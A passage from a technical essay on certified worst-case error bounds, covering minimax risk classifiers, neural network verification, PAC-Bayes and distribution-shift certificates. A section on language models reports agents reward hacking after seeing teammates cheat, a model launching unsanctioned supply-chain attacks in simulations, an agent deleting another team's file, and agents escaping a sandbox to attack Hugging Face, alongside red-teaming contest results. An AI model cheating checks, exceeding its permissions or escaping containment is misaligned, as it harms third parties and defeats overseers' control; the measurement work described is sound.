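All the errors were within the bounds, but the bounds are not guaranteed with high confidence, because Mazuelas and colleagues set each margin to 0.25/√n. With about 200 features, the formula in step 3 gives a margin of about 2.1/√n for 95% confidence, more than eight times as large. For a feature that equals 1 half the time, a margin of 0.25/√n covers the true mean only about 38% of the time.

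Smaller margins often give a better classifier, because margins that are safe for every distribution are usually much wider than the actual errors in the averages. The 2022 paper therefore recommends training with small margins λ and then certifying the result with larger margins λ′. The certified bound is

R* + (λ′ − λ)·|μ|.

In the spam example, training with a margin of 0.01 gives an R* of 0.11. Certifying with a margin of 0.05 adds 0.04, which brings the bound back to 0.15.

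R* can be far too low when the margins are too small. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2023) used margins of one standard error on 13 datasets, most of them with thousands of gene measurements for a few dozen or a few hundred patients. R* was below the cross-validated error on four of them. The largest discrepancy was on GLIOMA, a brain tumour dataset with 50 samples and 4,434 variables, where R* was 0.18 and the measured error was 0.38. The measured error is itself uncertain with so few samples, but R* had no guarantee here because a margin of one standard error misses about a third of the true means.

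The maximum in φ raises another difficulty. It should cover every possible input, but the experiments generally used only the training inputs. Mazuelas and colleagues proved a correction for using a sample of s inputs. With k labels, the correction is a multiple, never less than one, of

6k √((4 + k(m + 1) ln s + ln(k/δ))/s).

With two labels, 2,000 features and 1,000 inputs, this is above 60, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 150 billion inputs. In their tests on two larger datasets, results from a sample of inputs quickly approached those from the full dataset, so the real effect is probably much smaller than the value from the formula. Still, a strict certificate needs a proved upper bound on φ over all inputs. This is easy to prove in the spam example, which has only two possible inputs.

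### The large-scale algorithm of November 2025

The linear programme has one constraint for every non-empty set of labels at every training input. That makes 1,023 constraints per input with ten labels, and about 10³⁰ with 100 labels. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids listing them all. It solves the problem with a few constraints and features, adds those that the current solution violates most, and repeats. To find the most violated constraint for an input, it sorts the labels by score and adds them to the set one at a time as long as this increases the violation.

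Training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took about 40 minutes with the new method, compared with 50 hours for an earlier one. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method returned an R* of 0.90, the error of guessing at random among ten labels. The new method returned 0.57.

| Dataset | Labels | Measured error | R* | 2R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
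| MNIST | 10 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.57 | above 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 | above 1 |

Bondugula and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the label with the highest score, so the last column is the relevant bound unless the user computes a tighter one. This bound is uninformative for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The bounds for images are loose because feature means constrain a distribution fairly weakly. Many distributions have nearly the same means as the real images but are much harder to classify, and the bound must hold for all of them.

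Even these figures are not certified bounds, because the margins are too narrow. Each margin was 0.01 times the feature's standard deviation, or about 2.5 standard errors for MNIST, whereas covering all 5,120 feature means at once with 95% confidence would take about 4.4. The algorithm also stops when no constraint is violated by more than 0.01, so the reported R* may be up to 0.01 too low. Adding the largest remaining violation to R* corrects this. In the two-label problems where the exact value could be computed, the average difference from it was at most 0.002.

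### More features need more data

Adding a feature cannot raise R* if the margins stay the same, because it puts another constraint on Nature. But for the margins to cover more means at once, they must be wider or be estimated from more examples.

Suppose the email provider starts with one feature, which records whether a message is spam, and 30% of the 738 messages are spam. The margin is then 0.05, the best rule is to call every message legitimate, and R* is 0.35. Adding the flag feature widens the margin to about 0.055 for each feature but lowers R* to about 0.155. If the provider then adds 1,998 uninformative features, the margins widen to 0.087 and R* rises to about 0.19. Bringing the margins back to 0.05 would take about 2,260 messages, roughly three times as many.

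The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a large feature map can be practical. The bound also depends on the multipliers, because the margins add λ·|μ| to it. Minimising this term sets many multipliers to zero, which removes features whose means are too uncertain to be useful.

More data alone can lower R* only to the minimax risk for the exact feature means. If the flag really matches the label 90% of the time, this limit is 0.10 in the spam example, even if another rule would do better on the true distribution. Lowering R* further requires new features. Mazuelas and colleagues proved that the limit falls to the lowest error any classifier could achieve as the number of suitable random features grows. The classifier's own error converges to the same value if the margins shrink slowly enough and the number of features does not grow too fast.

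### Features from a neural network

The features can come from the last hidden layer of a neural network. If the network was trained on other data, the features are fixed in advance, and the formula in step 3 applies whatever the network's size or architecture. For the image datasets, Bondugula and his co-authors used 512 features from ResNet18, a standard image network. These count as fixed if ResNet18 was not trained on the same images.

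Features learned from the same examples can make the bound false. Suppose a network memorises 738 messages whose labels came from coin tosses, and the only feature is whether the network's prediction matches the label. The feature's training average is 1, so a margin of 0.05 gives an R* of 0.05, but the network is wrong half the time on new messages.

The simplest remedy is to train the network on one part of the data and estimate the feature means on the other. With 738 fresh messages, the average match in this example would be close to 1/2, and so would R*. For a useful network with a fresh-data accuracy of τ, this single feature gives R* = 1 − τ + λ, which is the ordinary bound from a test set. Adding features may give a better rule, and the bound for that rule needs no further test data.

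One can also use all the data twice, with wider margins that cover every feature that training could have chosen. The width depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of this family of features, which measures how well they can fit random noise. If the complexity is at most R/√n, the features lie between −1 and 1, and two labels are equally common, the formula in the 2022 paper gives a margin of about 0.14 + 0.05R for 738 examples at 95% confidence. This is practical for simple families such as single thresholds. For a network flexible enough that R is 20, the margin would exceed 1, the largest value a feature can take, and the constraints would hardly restrict Nature.

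*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea of covering a whole family to *boosting*, which builds a classifier by combining many simple rules. It defines the uncertainty set using all the candidate rules, including those the final classifier does not use. The bound therefore still holds when the algorithm chooses among the rules after seeing the data, provided that the margin covers the error in the averages for the whole family.

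## Bounding the worst case of a network that is already trained

Training a minimax risk classifier computes both the rule and a bound on its error. Most developers instead train a network for accuracy and look for a bound afterwards. By then the weights are fixed, so it no longer matters that the loss is non-convex in them. The remaining problem is the inner maximisation over Nature's choices.

For a fixed predictor f, the average risk is linear in Nature's prior, so a prior concentrated on the single worst state attains the maximum. If an attacker can alter each input separately, as in the adversarial-examples game, the adversarial risk is the average of the maximum losses for each input. A *verifier*, a program that tries to prove bounds on a network's outputs, can therefore work on one input at a time.

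Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state the problem in a general form. Let S be the set of inputs that Nature may choose, and let ψ measure how badly an output violates some requirement, with zero or less meaning no violation. For an image classifier, S might contain every image within ε of a given photograph, and ψ could be the best wrong label's score minus the right label's score. The worst violation is

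V = max over x in S of ψ(f(x)).

A *sound certificate* is a number C that is never below V. If C is zero or less, the requirement holds for every input in S. If C is positive, the requirement may still hold, because C may be well above V.

### What a search can prove

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to analyse by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂),

where each input lies between −1 and 1. Suppose f is the score of a wrong label, and the right label always scores 2.5. The largest value of f is 2, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so no allowed input changes the label. A verifier has to prove this without knowing the maximum in advance.

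Gradient search moves the input in the direction that raises f fastest. Both hidden units output zero at and near the point (−0.5, 0), so a search that starts there has no slope to follow and returns 0. The same happens from a quarter of all starting points, while the rest lead to 2. Both results are lower bounds on the maximum, because the network produces these outputs, but neither shows that the output stays below 2.5 for every other input.

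Many verifiers run an attack first, because a successful attack disproves the claimed bound. They attempt a proof only if the attack fails, since inputs it did not try could still violate the bound. The interrogation of learned estimators has the same limitation.

### Grids in more than one dimension

For a normal mean with one unknown parameter, a grid and a Lipschitz constant gave an upper bound on an estimate's risk. The method also works in principle for networks with many inputs, but the number of grid points grows too fast for it to be practical. A spacing that needs 141 points in one dimension needs 141¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²¹, in ten, which would take about 100,000 years at a billion evaluations a second. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a grid with just two settings per value would have about 10⁹²⁵ points.

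A Lipschitz constant can also give a bound from a single evaluation. In the small network, f is 0 at the centre, and neither input can move more than 1 from there. Each layer can at most double the largest change in its inputs, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 × 2 = 4, and f is at most 4. The true constant is 2, which would give the exact maximum. But finding the true constant of a large network requires finding its steepest slope over all inputs, which is another hard maximisation. This is one reason to build networks with a small, known constant, as in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

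### Passing bounds from layer to layer

*Interval propagation* computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first hidden unit outputs between 0 and 2. The second has the same range, which gives f ≤ 4. This bound is loose because the first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Interval propagation does not account for both units depending on the same x₂.

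A *linear relaxation* keeps track of this dependence. When a unit's input s lies between −2 and 2, relu(s) is never above the straight line (s + 2)/2, which meets it at both ends. More generally, if s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line is u(s − l)/(u − l). Adding the lines for the two units gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That still doesn't prove that f stays below 2.5.

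Both methods are sound because they replace the set of outputs that the hidden units can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle, and enlarging a set cannot lower the maximum over it. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no approximation, because ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. All the looseness comes from *unstable* units, whose inputs can have either sign.

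If a hidden unit has a negative weight in the next layer, an upper bound on the output needs a lower bound on that unit. The line αs is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can choose α. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these bounds by gradient ascent. Every choice of α gives a valid certificate, so stopping the search early only makes the bound looser. Gradient search over the inputs gives only a lower bound on the maximum output, so it cannot certify the worst case.

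### Splitting the problem

*Branch and bound* divides the inputs into cases and bounds each case separately. One way to do this is to pick an unstable unit and treat positive and negative values of its input as two cases. The unit is then exactly linear in each. For the small network, the cases are:

| Case | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
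| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 |

If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first unit outputs zero, and the line for the second never exceeds 2. This is below 2.5, so the verifier can drop the case. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also has to split on the second unit. Both resulting cases have a bound of 2. Together with the second row, they cover every input, so the label cannot change.

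With n unstable units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Each of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 hidden units, so there could be as many as about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases per network. In practice, verifiers discard most of them in large groups. Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

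### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the requirement or finds an input that violates it. No known complete verifier is fast on every network, and probably none exists, because such a verifier could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is something like "A or B or not C".

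The translation into a network needs only one hidden layer. The inputs a, b and c are 1 when A, B and C are true and 0 when they are false. The unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" is false, and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs sum to zero only when every clause is true.

Nature could choose an input such as 1/2, which is neither true nor false. Two more units for each variable prevent this by computing relu(a) − relu(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output of the network adds up these terms, and the sum is required to be zero. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

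A complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Gokavarapu and colleagues state that any complete verifier must take exponential time on some networks. That is also widely believed, but it depends on an unproved assumption about problems such as 3-SAT that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

This result concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and trained networks may be much easier. It also doesn't rule out fast verifiers that are sound but incomplete, such as interval propagation. These sometimes fail to prove a requirement that is true.

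### The 2026 verification competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. In some problems, small changes to an image must not change its label. Others covered the stability of a drone's controller, the limits of a power grid, or the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

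α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
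| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators include far larger networks than the classifiers, but Nature controls only five numbers, and the verifier settled all but one of the 21 problems. The type of training also matters, because it affects how many units are unstable over the allowed inputs.

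The designers often chose problems for their difficulty, so the overall figure of 94% does not measure the share of ordinary inputs for which a proof is possible. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images for which basic bound propagation was enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then propagates bounds without splitting, proved none of the 200 problems that remained. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of them, which shows how much splitting and tighter relaxations can add.

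A claimed proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, only searches for high and low outputs, and its developer states that its claims of safety are unsound. On the image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and penalties for two incorrect results. Across the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

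Many verifiers are designed for exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations to finite precision, so its output may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

### From individual images to an error rate

Proofs about individual images can give a bound on a classifier's adversarial risk. One of the 2026 benchmarks came from an attempt to verify six networks on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had undergone *certified training*, which aims to make such proofs easier. The upper bound on the error under attack counts every image without a proof as an error. The lower bound leaves out the images on which the verifier ran out of time, and takes the rest of the unproved images to be confirmed errors. For the four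 CIFAR-10 networks, the bounds are:

| Largest change to a colour value | Network | Error on unaltered images | Lower bound under attack | Upper bound under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 255 | standard | 16.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| 2 out of 255 | wide | 14.6% | 25.4% | 39.7% |
| 8 out of 255 | standard | 42.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| 8 out of 255 | wide | 42.3% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

With changes of up to 2, the wide network may be either more or less robust than the standard one. Its certified error is higher, but the verifier timed out on 14% of its images, compared with 7% for the standard network. With changes of up to 8, the verifier timed out on little more than 1%, and the bounds on the worst-case error nearly meet, at a high value.

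These figures apply to the 10,000 test images. If those images were drawn independently and not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points for new images. With 95% confidence, the first network's error on new images is then at most 35.2%, even if an attacker changes each image by up to 2. This bound is a full certificate, even though nobody has shown that the network is the best possible.

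### Verifying transformers

The competition also included a vision transformer benchmark with two very small networks, each with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler alternative. Each colour value in an image may change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

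Attention is harder to bound than relu because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Unlike relu, it can't be described exactly by a straight line on each side of zero, so splitting a unit into two cases may leave a loose bound in both. α,β-CROWN extends branch and bound to such functions. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers that aims to extend verification to large GPT models.

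Almost a third of the competition's main-track problems involve language, but none requires verifying a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the corresponding points. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

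Such a proof covers infinitely many points, including ones that correspond to no sentence, but it may miss a real paraphrase of the question that falls outside the box. Proving that every paraphrase lies inside the box would require bounding the model that produces the numbers, which is the harder part of the system.

### Nature's choices against a language model

For a chatbot or an agent that acts through software tools, the fixed predictor is the whole system, including the weights, the developer's instructions, the sampling settings and any filters. Nature chooses everything else that reaches the model: the user's prompt, the documents and web pages in its context, the outputs of its tools, and messages from other agents. The risk R(x) is the probability of a forbidden action given these inputs, x, over the model's random sampling.

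The resulting set is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so Nature needs a plan for responding to each action. A verifier also needs a precise formula for the requirement, but a requirement such as "the agent must not cheat" often takes a person or another model to judge.

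Leaving context out of the set, for example by testing agents only on their own, can make a system look much safer than it is. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

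### What red-teaming measures

*Red-teaming* is a search for inputs that make a system fail. In a contest in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 language models and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it. But The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attackers broke every model. In a later contest, Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, counted over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model again failed at least once.

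The average depends on who makes the attempts and how good they are, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A single success shows that R(x) is above zero for some input, and repeating the attack can strengthen the bound. If the same input succeeds in all 50 fresh runs, the worst-case risk is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. No number of failed attacks gives a comparable upper bound on the risk from untried inputs.

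Automated red-teaming can test many more situations, but it has the same limitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used language models to simulate cybersecurity tests and recorded whether the model under test attacked targets outside its task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulations cover only situations that the simulating models produce. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result is evidence about the model itself, and the rate may be lower with the filters on.

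### An average over 25 scenarios

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its reward-hacking score as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

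GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. In the game, this is its average risk when Nature picks each of the 25 scenarios with equal probability. Its highest rate in any single scenario must be at least 0.8%, and could be as high as 20% (25 × 0.8%) if the agent never cheated in the other 24. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 4.1% is high enough for an agent to have cheated every time in one scenario, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is high enough for two. The models' actual rates may be spread much more evenly across scenarios, but this cannot be determined from the average alone.

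Sampling error makes the maximum even less certain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's average is 1.2% to 7.8%. Five runs without cheating rule out only cheating rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. More runs would tighten this bound for the 25 scenarios in the test, but would not extend it to other scenarios.

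### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Random testing can give an upper bound on a network's average failure rate, but not on its worst-case error. If 3,000 independent runs on randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the average failure rate for prompts of that kind is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Both figures assume that the testers can recognise every failure and that future prompts come from the same distribution.

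Even an average failure rate of one in a million doesn't limit the worst case, because a prompt that almost never occurs in ordinary use may make the system fail every time. Random testing would be very unlikely to find that prompt, but an attacker who knows it can use it in every conversation. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attackers broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

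Testers can also estimate the probability of a forbidden output for each prompt in a sample, fit a curve to the highest probabilities, and extrapolate to predict the highest probability among many more prompts. This can warn of failures too rare to appear in a test. But the prediction is an upper bound only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Even then, it applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same source, not to prompts designed to cause a failure.

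For some requirements, we can prove an upper bound without analysing the language model. If an agent's software account has no permission to delete files, the agent cannot delete them whatever the prompt. This proof assumes that the model can produce any output, which is the loosest possible relaxation, and relies on the surrounding software to block the harmful ones. The bound fails if the software has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

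## Bounding error over all distributions close to a known one

Random tests bound a system's average error on inputs like those in the test, and a verifier bounds its error when somebody alters each input within fixed limits. Many deployments fall between these cases. A clinic's patients differ somewhat from those in a trial, and next year's emails will differ from last year's. In the minimax game, Nature then chooses a whole distribution Q that must stay close to the known distribution P. Minimax risk classifiers limited Nature's choice by constraining the means of chosen features. The bounds below instead assume a limit on how far Q departs from P, and they apply to any predictor whose weights are already fixed.

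### When deployment matches testing

The earlier bound of 0.1% from 3,000 tests without an error holds because a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% would pass them all with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5%. In general, n independent tests without an error bound the error rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. One error among the 3,000 tests raises the bound to 0.16%, and three errors to 0.26%.

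The bound assumes that the classifier was chosen without using the test results. A developer who tests 100 classifiers and deploys one that made no errors can claim only that its error rate is at most about 0.25%, because any of the 100 could have passed by luck.

A *PAC-Bayes* certificate bounds the error from the training data, without setting any aside for testing. The developer first fixes a distribution A over networks, for example by giving every weight its own normal distribution. Training turns this into a second distribution B, and the deployed classifier draws fresh weights from B for each prediction. Let ê be the average error of these random networks on the n training examples, and e their true error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

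kl(ê, e) ≤ [KL(B, A) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

KL(B, A) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution over weights, and kl is the same measure applied to two error rates. The certificate is the largest e that satisfies the inequality.

A is a distribution over classifiers, not over states of Nature, though the literature also calls it a "prior". A prior over states of Nature gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every procedure. Any A chosen before seeing the data instead gives a valid upper bound on the error of one random classifier, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

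García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trained small networks to minimise this bound. In one run on the MNIST digits, the training error was 17.4% and the right-hand side was about 0.065, which gives a certificate of 33.5% at 97.5% confidence. The test error was 16.3%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 10,000 test images, would give a bound of 17.7% at the same confidence. The network with the average weights had a test error of 9.6%, but the certificate does not cover that network.

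Their best certificates were 31.5% on MNIST and 73.8% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 90%. The CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 parameters. The bound was 75.8% for a network with about 316,000 parameters, but there was no useful bound for networks with nine or more layers. The divergence tends to grow with the number of weights, so large networks are hard to certify this way. Choosing A with the help of some of the data tightens the bound, but García-Pérez and colleagues regard this as equivalent to using an ordinary test set on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10. Fresh test data usually gives a better certificate for a deployed network.

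### Letting Nature reweight the cases

Now suppose Nature can make any kind of case (an input with its true label) up to c times as common as it was in testing. Formally, Nature may choose any distribution Q with Q(S) ≤ cP(S) for every set of cases S.

Let E be the set of cases that the classifier gets wrong, so that P(E) is its error rate e. Taking S = E gives Q(E) ≤ ce, and no probability exceeds 1, so the error under Q is at most min(1, ce). Nature can always reach this limit:

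- If ce is at most 1, Nature multiplies the probability of every case in E by c and scales down all the other cases equally.
- If ce is above 1, Nature moves all the probability onto E, which requires a factor of only 1/e.

The worst-case error is therefore exactly min(1, ce). With e = 0.1%, it is 5% for c = 50 and 100% for c = 1,000, where the bound is useless. The proof depends only on which cases the classifier gets wrong, so it needs no convexity and holds for a neural network of any size. The 95% confidence from the 3,000 tests still applies, because multiplying by c involves no further sampling. Certifying a worst-case error of at most 1% at c = 50 would take about 15,000 tests without an error.

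When the loss can take values other than 0 and 1, the worst-case distribution concentrates on the cases with the highest loss. The worst-case risk is then the average loss over the worst 1/c of cases, or the worst 2% when c is 50.

The factor c determines how small a subgroup the bound can cover. Looking only at a group that makes up a share s of the tested cases multiplies the probability of each case in it by 1/s, so the bound covers every group with a share of at least 1/c, which is 2% when c = 50. After 3,000 tests without an error, the error rate is then at most 5% in all such groups, including those nobody has defined.

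Reweighting P cannot make an impossible input possible, however. If a kind of input has probability zero under P, it has probability zero under every Q that Nature may choose, so the certificate gives no information about it. Nor does the certificate cover a familiar input with a label it never had under P, such as a harmless phrase that fraudsters start to use. It covers very rare inputs little better, because an attacker who keeps reusing a one-in-a-billion prompt raises its probability by a factor far larger than any useful c.

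The bound can easily allow for a small share of new kinds of case. If up to 1% of deployment cases are of kinds absent from testing, and the rest are at most 50 times as common as in testing, the error is at most 1% + 5% = 6%. The developer then needs evidence that new kinds make up no more than 1% of deployment cases.

### Letting inputs move

The bound covers inputs that never appeared in testing only if Nature can move probability to them. Let cost(x, x′) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′, such as the distance between two images. The *Wasserstein distance* between P and Q is the smallest average cost of turning one into the other. Nature may choose any Q within distance ρ of P, and each input keeps its label when it moves.

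For every λ ≥ 0,

worst-case risk ≤ λρ + average over x of sup over x′ of [loss(x′) − λ·cost(x, x′)].

The number λ sets the penalty on Nature's moves. To prove the bound, suppose that Nature moves x to x′. By the definition of a supremum, loss(x′) is at most the supremum for x plus λ·cost(x, x′). Averaging over all the moves shows that the average loss is at most the average supremum plus λρ. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites several proofs that, under suitable conditions, the best choice of λ makes the bound exact.

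Suppose a classifier gets 1% of cases wrong, another 9% are 0.1 away from the nearest input it would misclassify, the remaining 90% are 1 away, and ρ is 0.005. Under 0-1 loss, the supremum for a case at distance D from an error is max(1 − λD, 0).

| λ | λρ | Average supremum | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |

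All three bounds are valid, and the second is exact. Nature can move 5% of the cases by 0.1 each, which uses up the budget of 0.005 and raises the error from 1% to 6%.

The hard part of the formula is the supremum, which is the inner maximisation again. A certificate needs an upper bound on it, which can come from methods such as those that verifiers use. In the example, a verifier might prove only that the 9% are at least 0.08 from an error. The best bound is then 0.0725, at λ = 12.5, which is looser but still valid. A search that missed the nearest errors would overestimate the distances, and the resulting bound could be lower than the true worst-case error.

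### Lipschitz bounds

The supremum is easy to bound if the loss cannot change faster than some constant L times the cost of the move. Setting λ = L, the gain in loss from any move is at most its price, so the supremum is just loss(x). The formula becomes

worst-case risk ≤ average loss under P + Lρ.

The 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A standard solution is to replace it with a loss that changes gradually with the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the best score of a wrong one. The new loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of γ or more, and falls linearly in between. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and if the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, it has a Lipschitz constant of K/γ. The error on any distribution within distance ρ of the known one is therefore at most the average of the new loss on the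 known distribution plus Kρ/γ. If the margin in the example above equals the distance to the nearest error, so that K = 1, then γ = 0.1 gives 0.06 again.

Gokavarapu and colleagues propose a certificate of this form, in which a verifier supplies the network's Lipschitz constant. They assume that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. Their proof fails under this assumption because moving an input may change its label.

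Suppose the right answer is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and a predictor always answers 0, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. If nearly all the test inputs are just below zero and all the deployment inputs are just above, the formula gives almost no increase in loss, but the predictor is wrong on every deployment input. The bound is correct if each input keeps its label when it shifts, as a photograph does when a camera adds noise, but it does not cover a population whose true labels change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

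### Concave certificates

A Lipschitz bound charges for every unit of movement at the steepest rate found anywhere, although many losses level off as inputs move further. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, takes advantage of this. Let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss that Nature can achieve by moving any one data point a distance of at most t. Draw the lowest concave curve C that never falls below Δ. Then

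worst-case risk ≤ average loss on the data + C(ρ).

The bound holds because moving a point a distance t raises its loss by at most C(t), and C is concave. The average of C(t) over all the moves is therefore at most C of the average distance, and the average distance is at most ρ. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, then C(t) is at most Lt, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

Bounding the rise in loss by a concave function of distance can give a much better result than using a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the loss is the square root of the prediction error, and the prediction changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. No Lipschitz constant exists, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. But moving an input by t raises the loss by at most √t, which is concave, so with ρ = 0.01 the worst-case risk is at most √0.01 = 0.1 above the average loss.

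Computing Δ exactly for a large network is usually infeasible, so Chu bounds it one layer at a time. A tanh unit, for example, has outputs between −1 and 1. If its input changes by 4, its output changes by at most 1.93, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows 4. The bounds for successive layers combine into a proved bound for the whole network. The gain depends on the architecture, since the new bound is the same as the Lipschitz one for linear layers, relu units and the cross-entropy loss.

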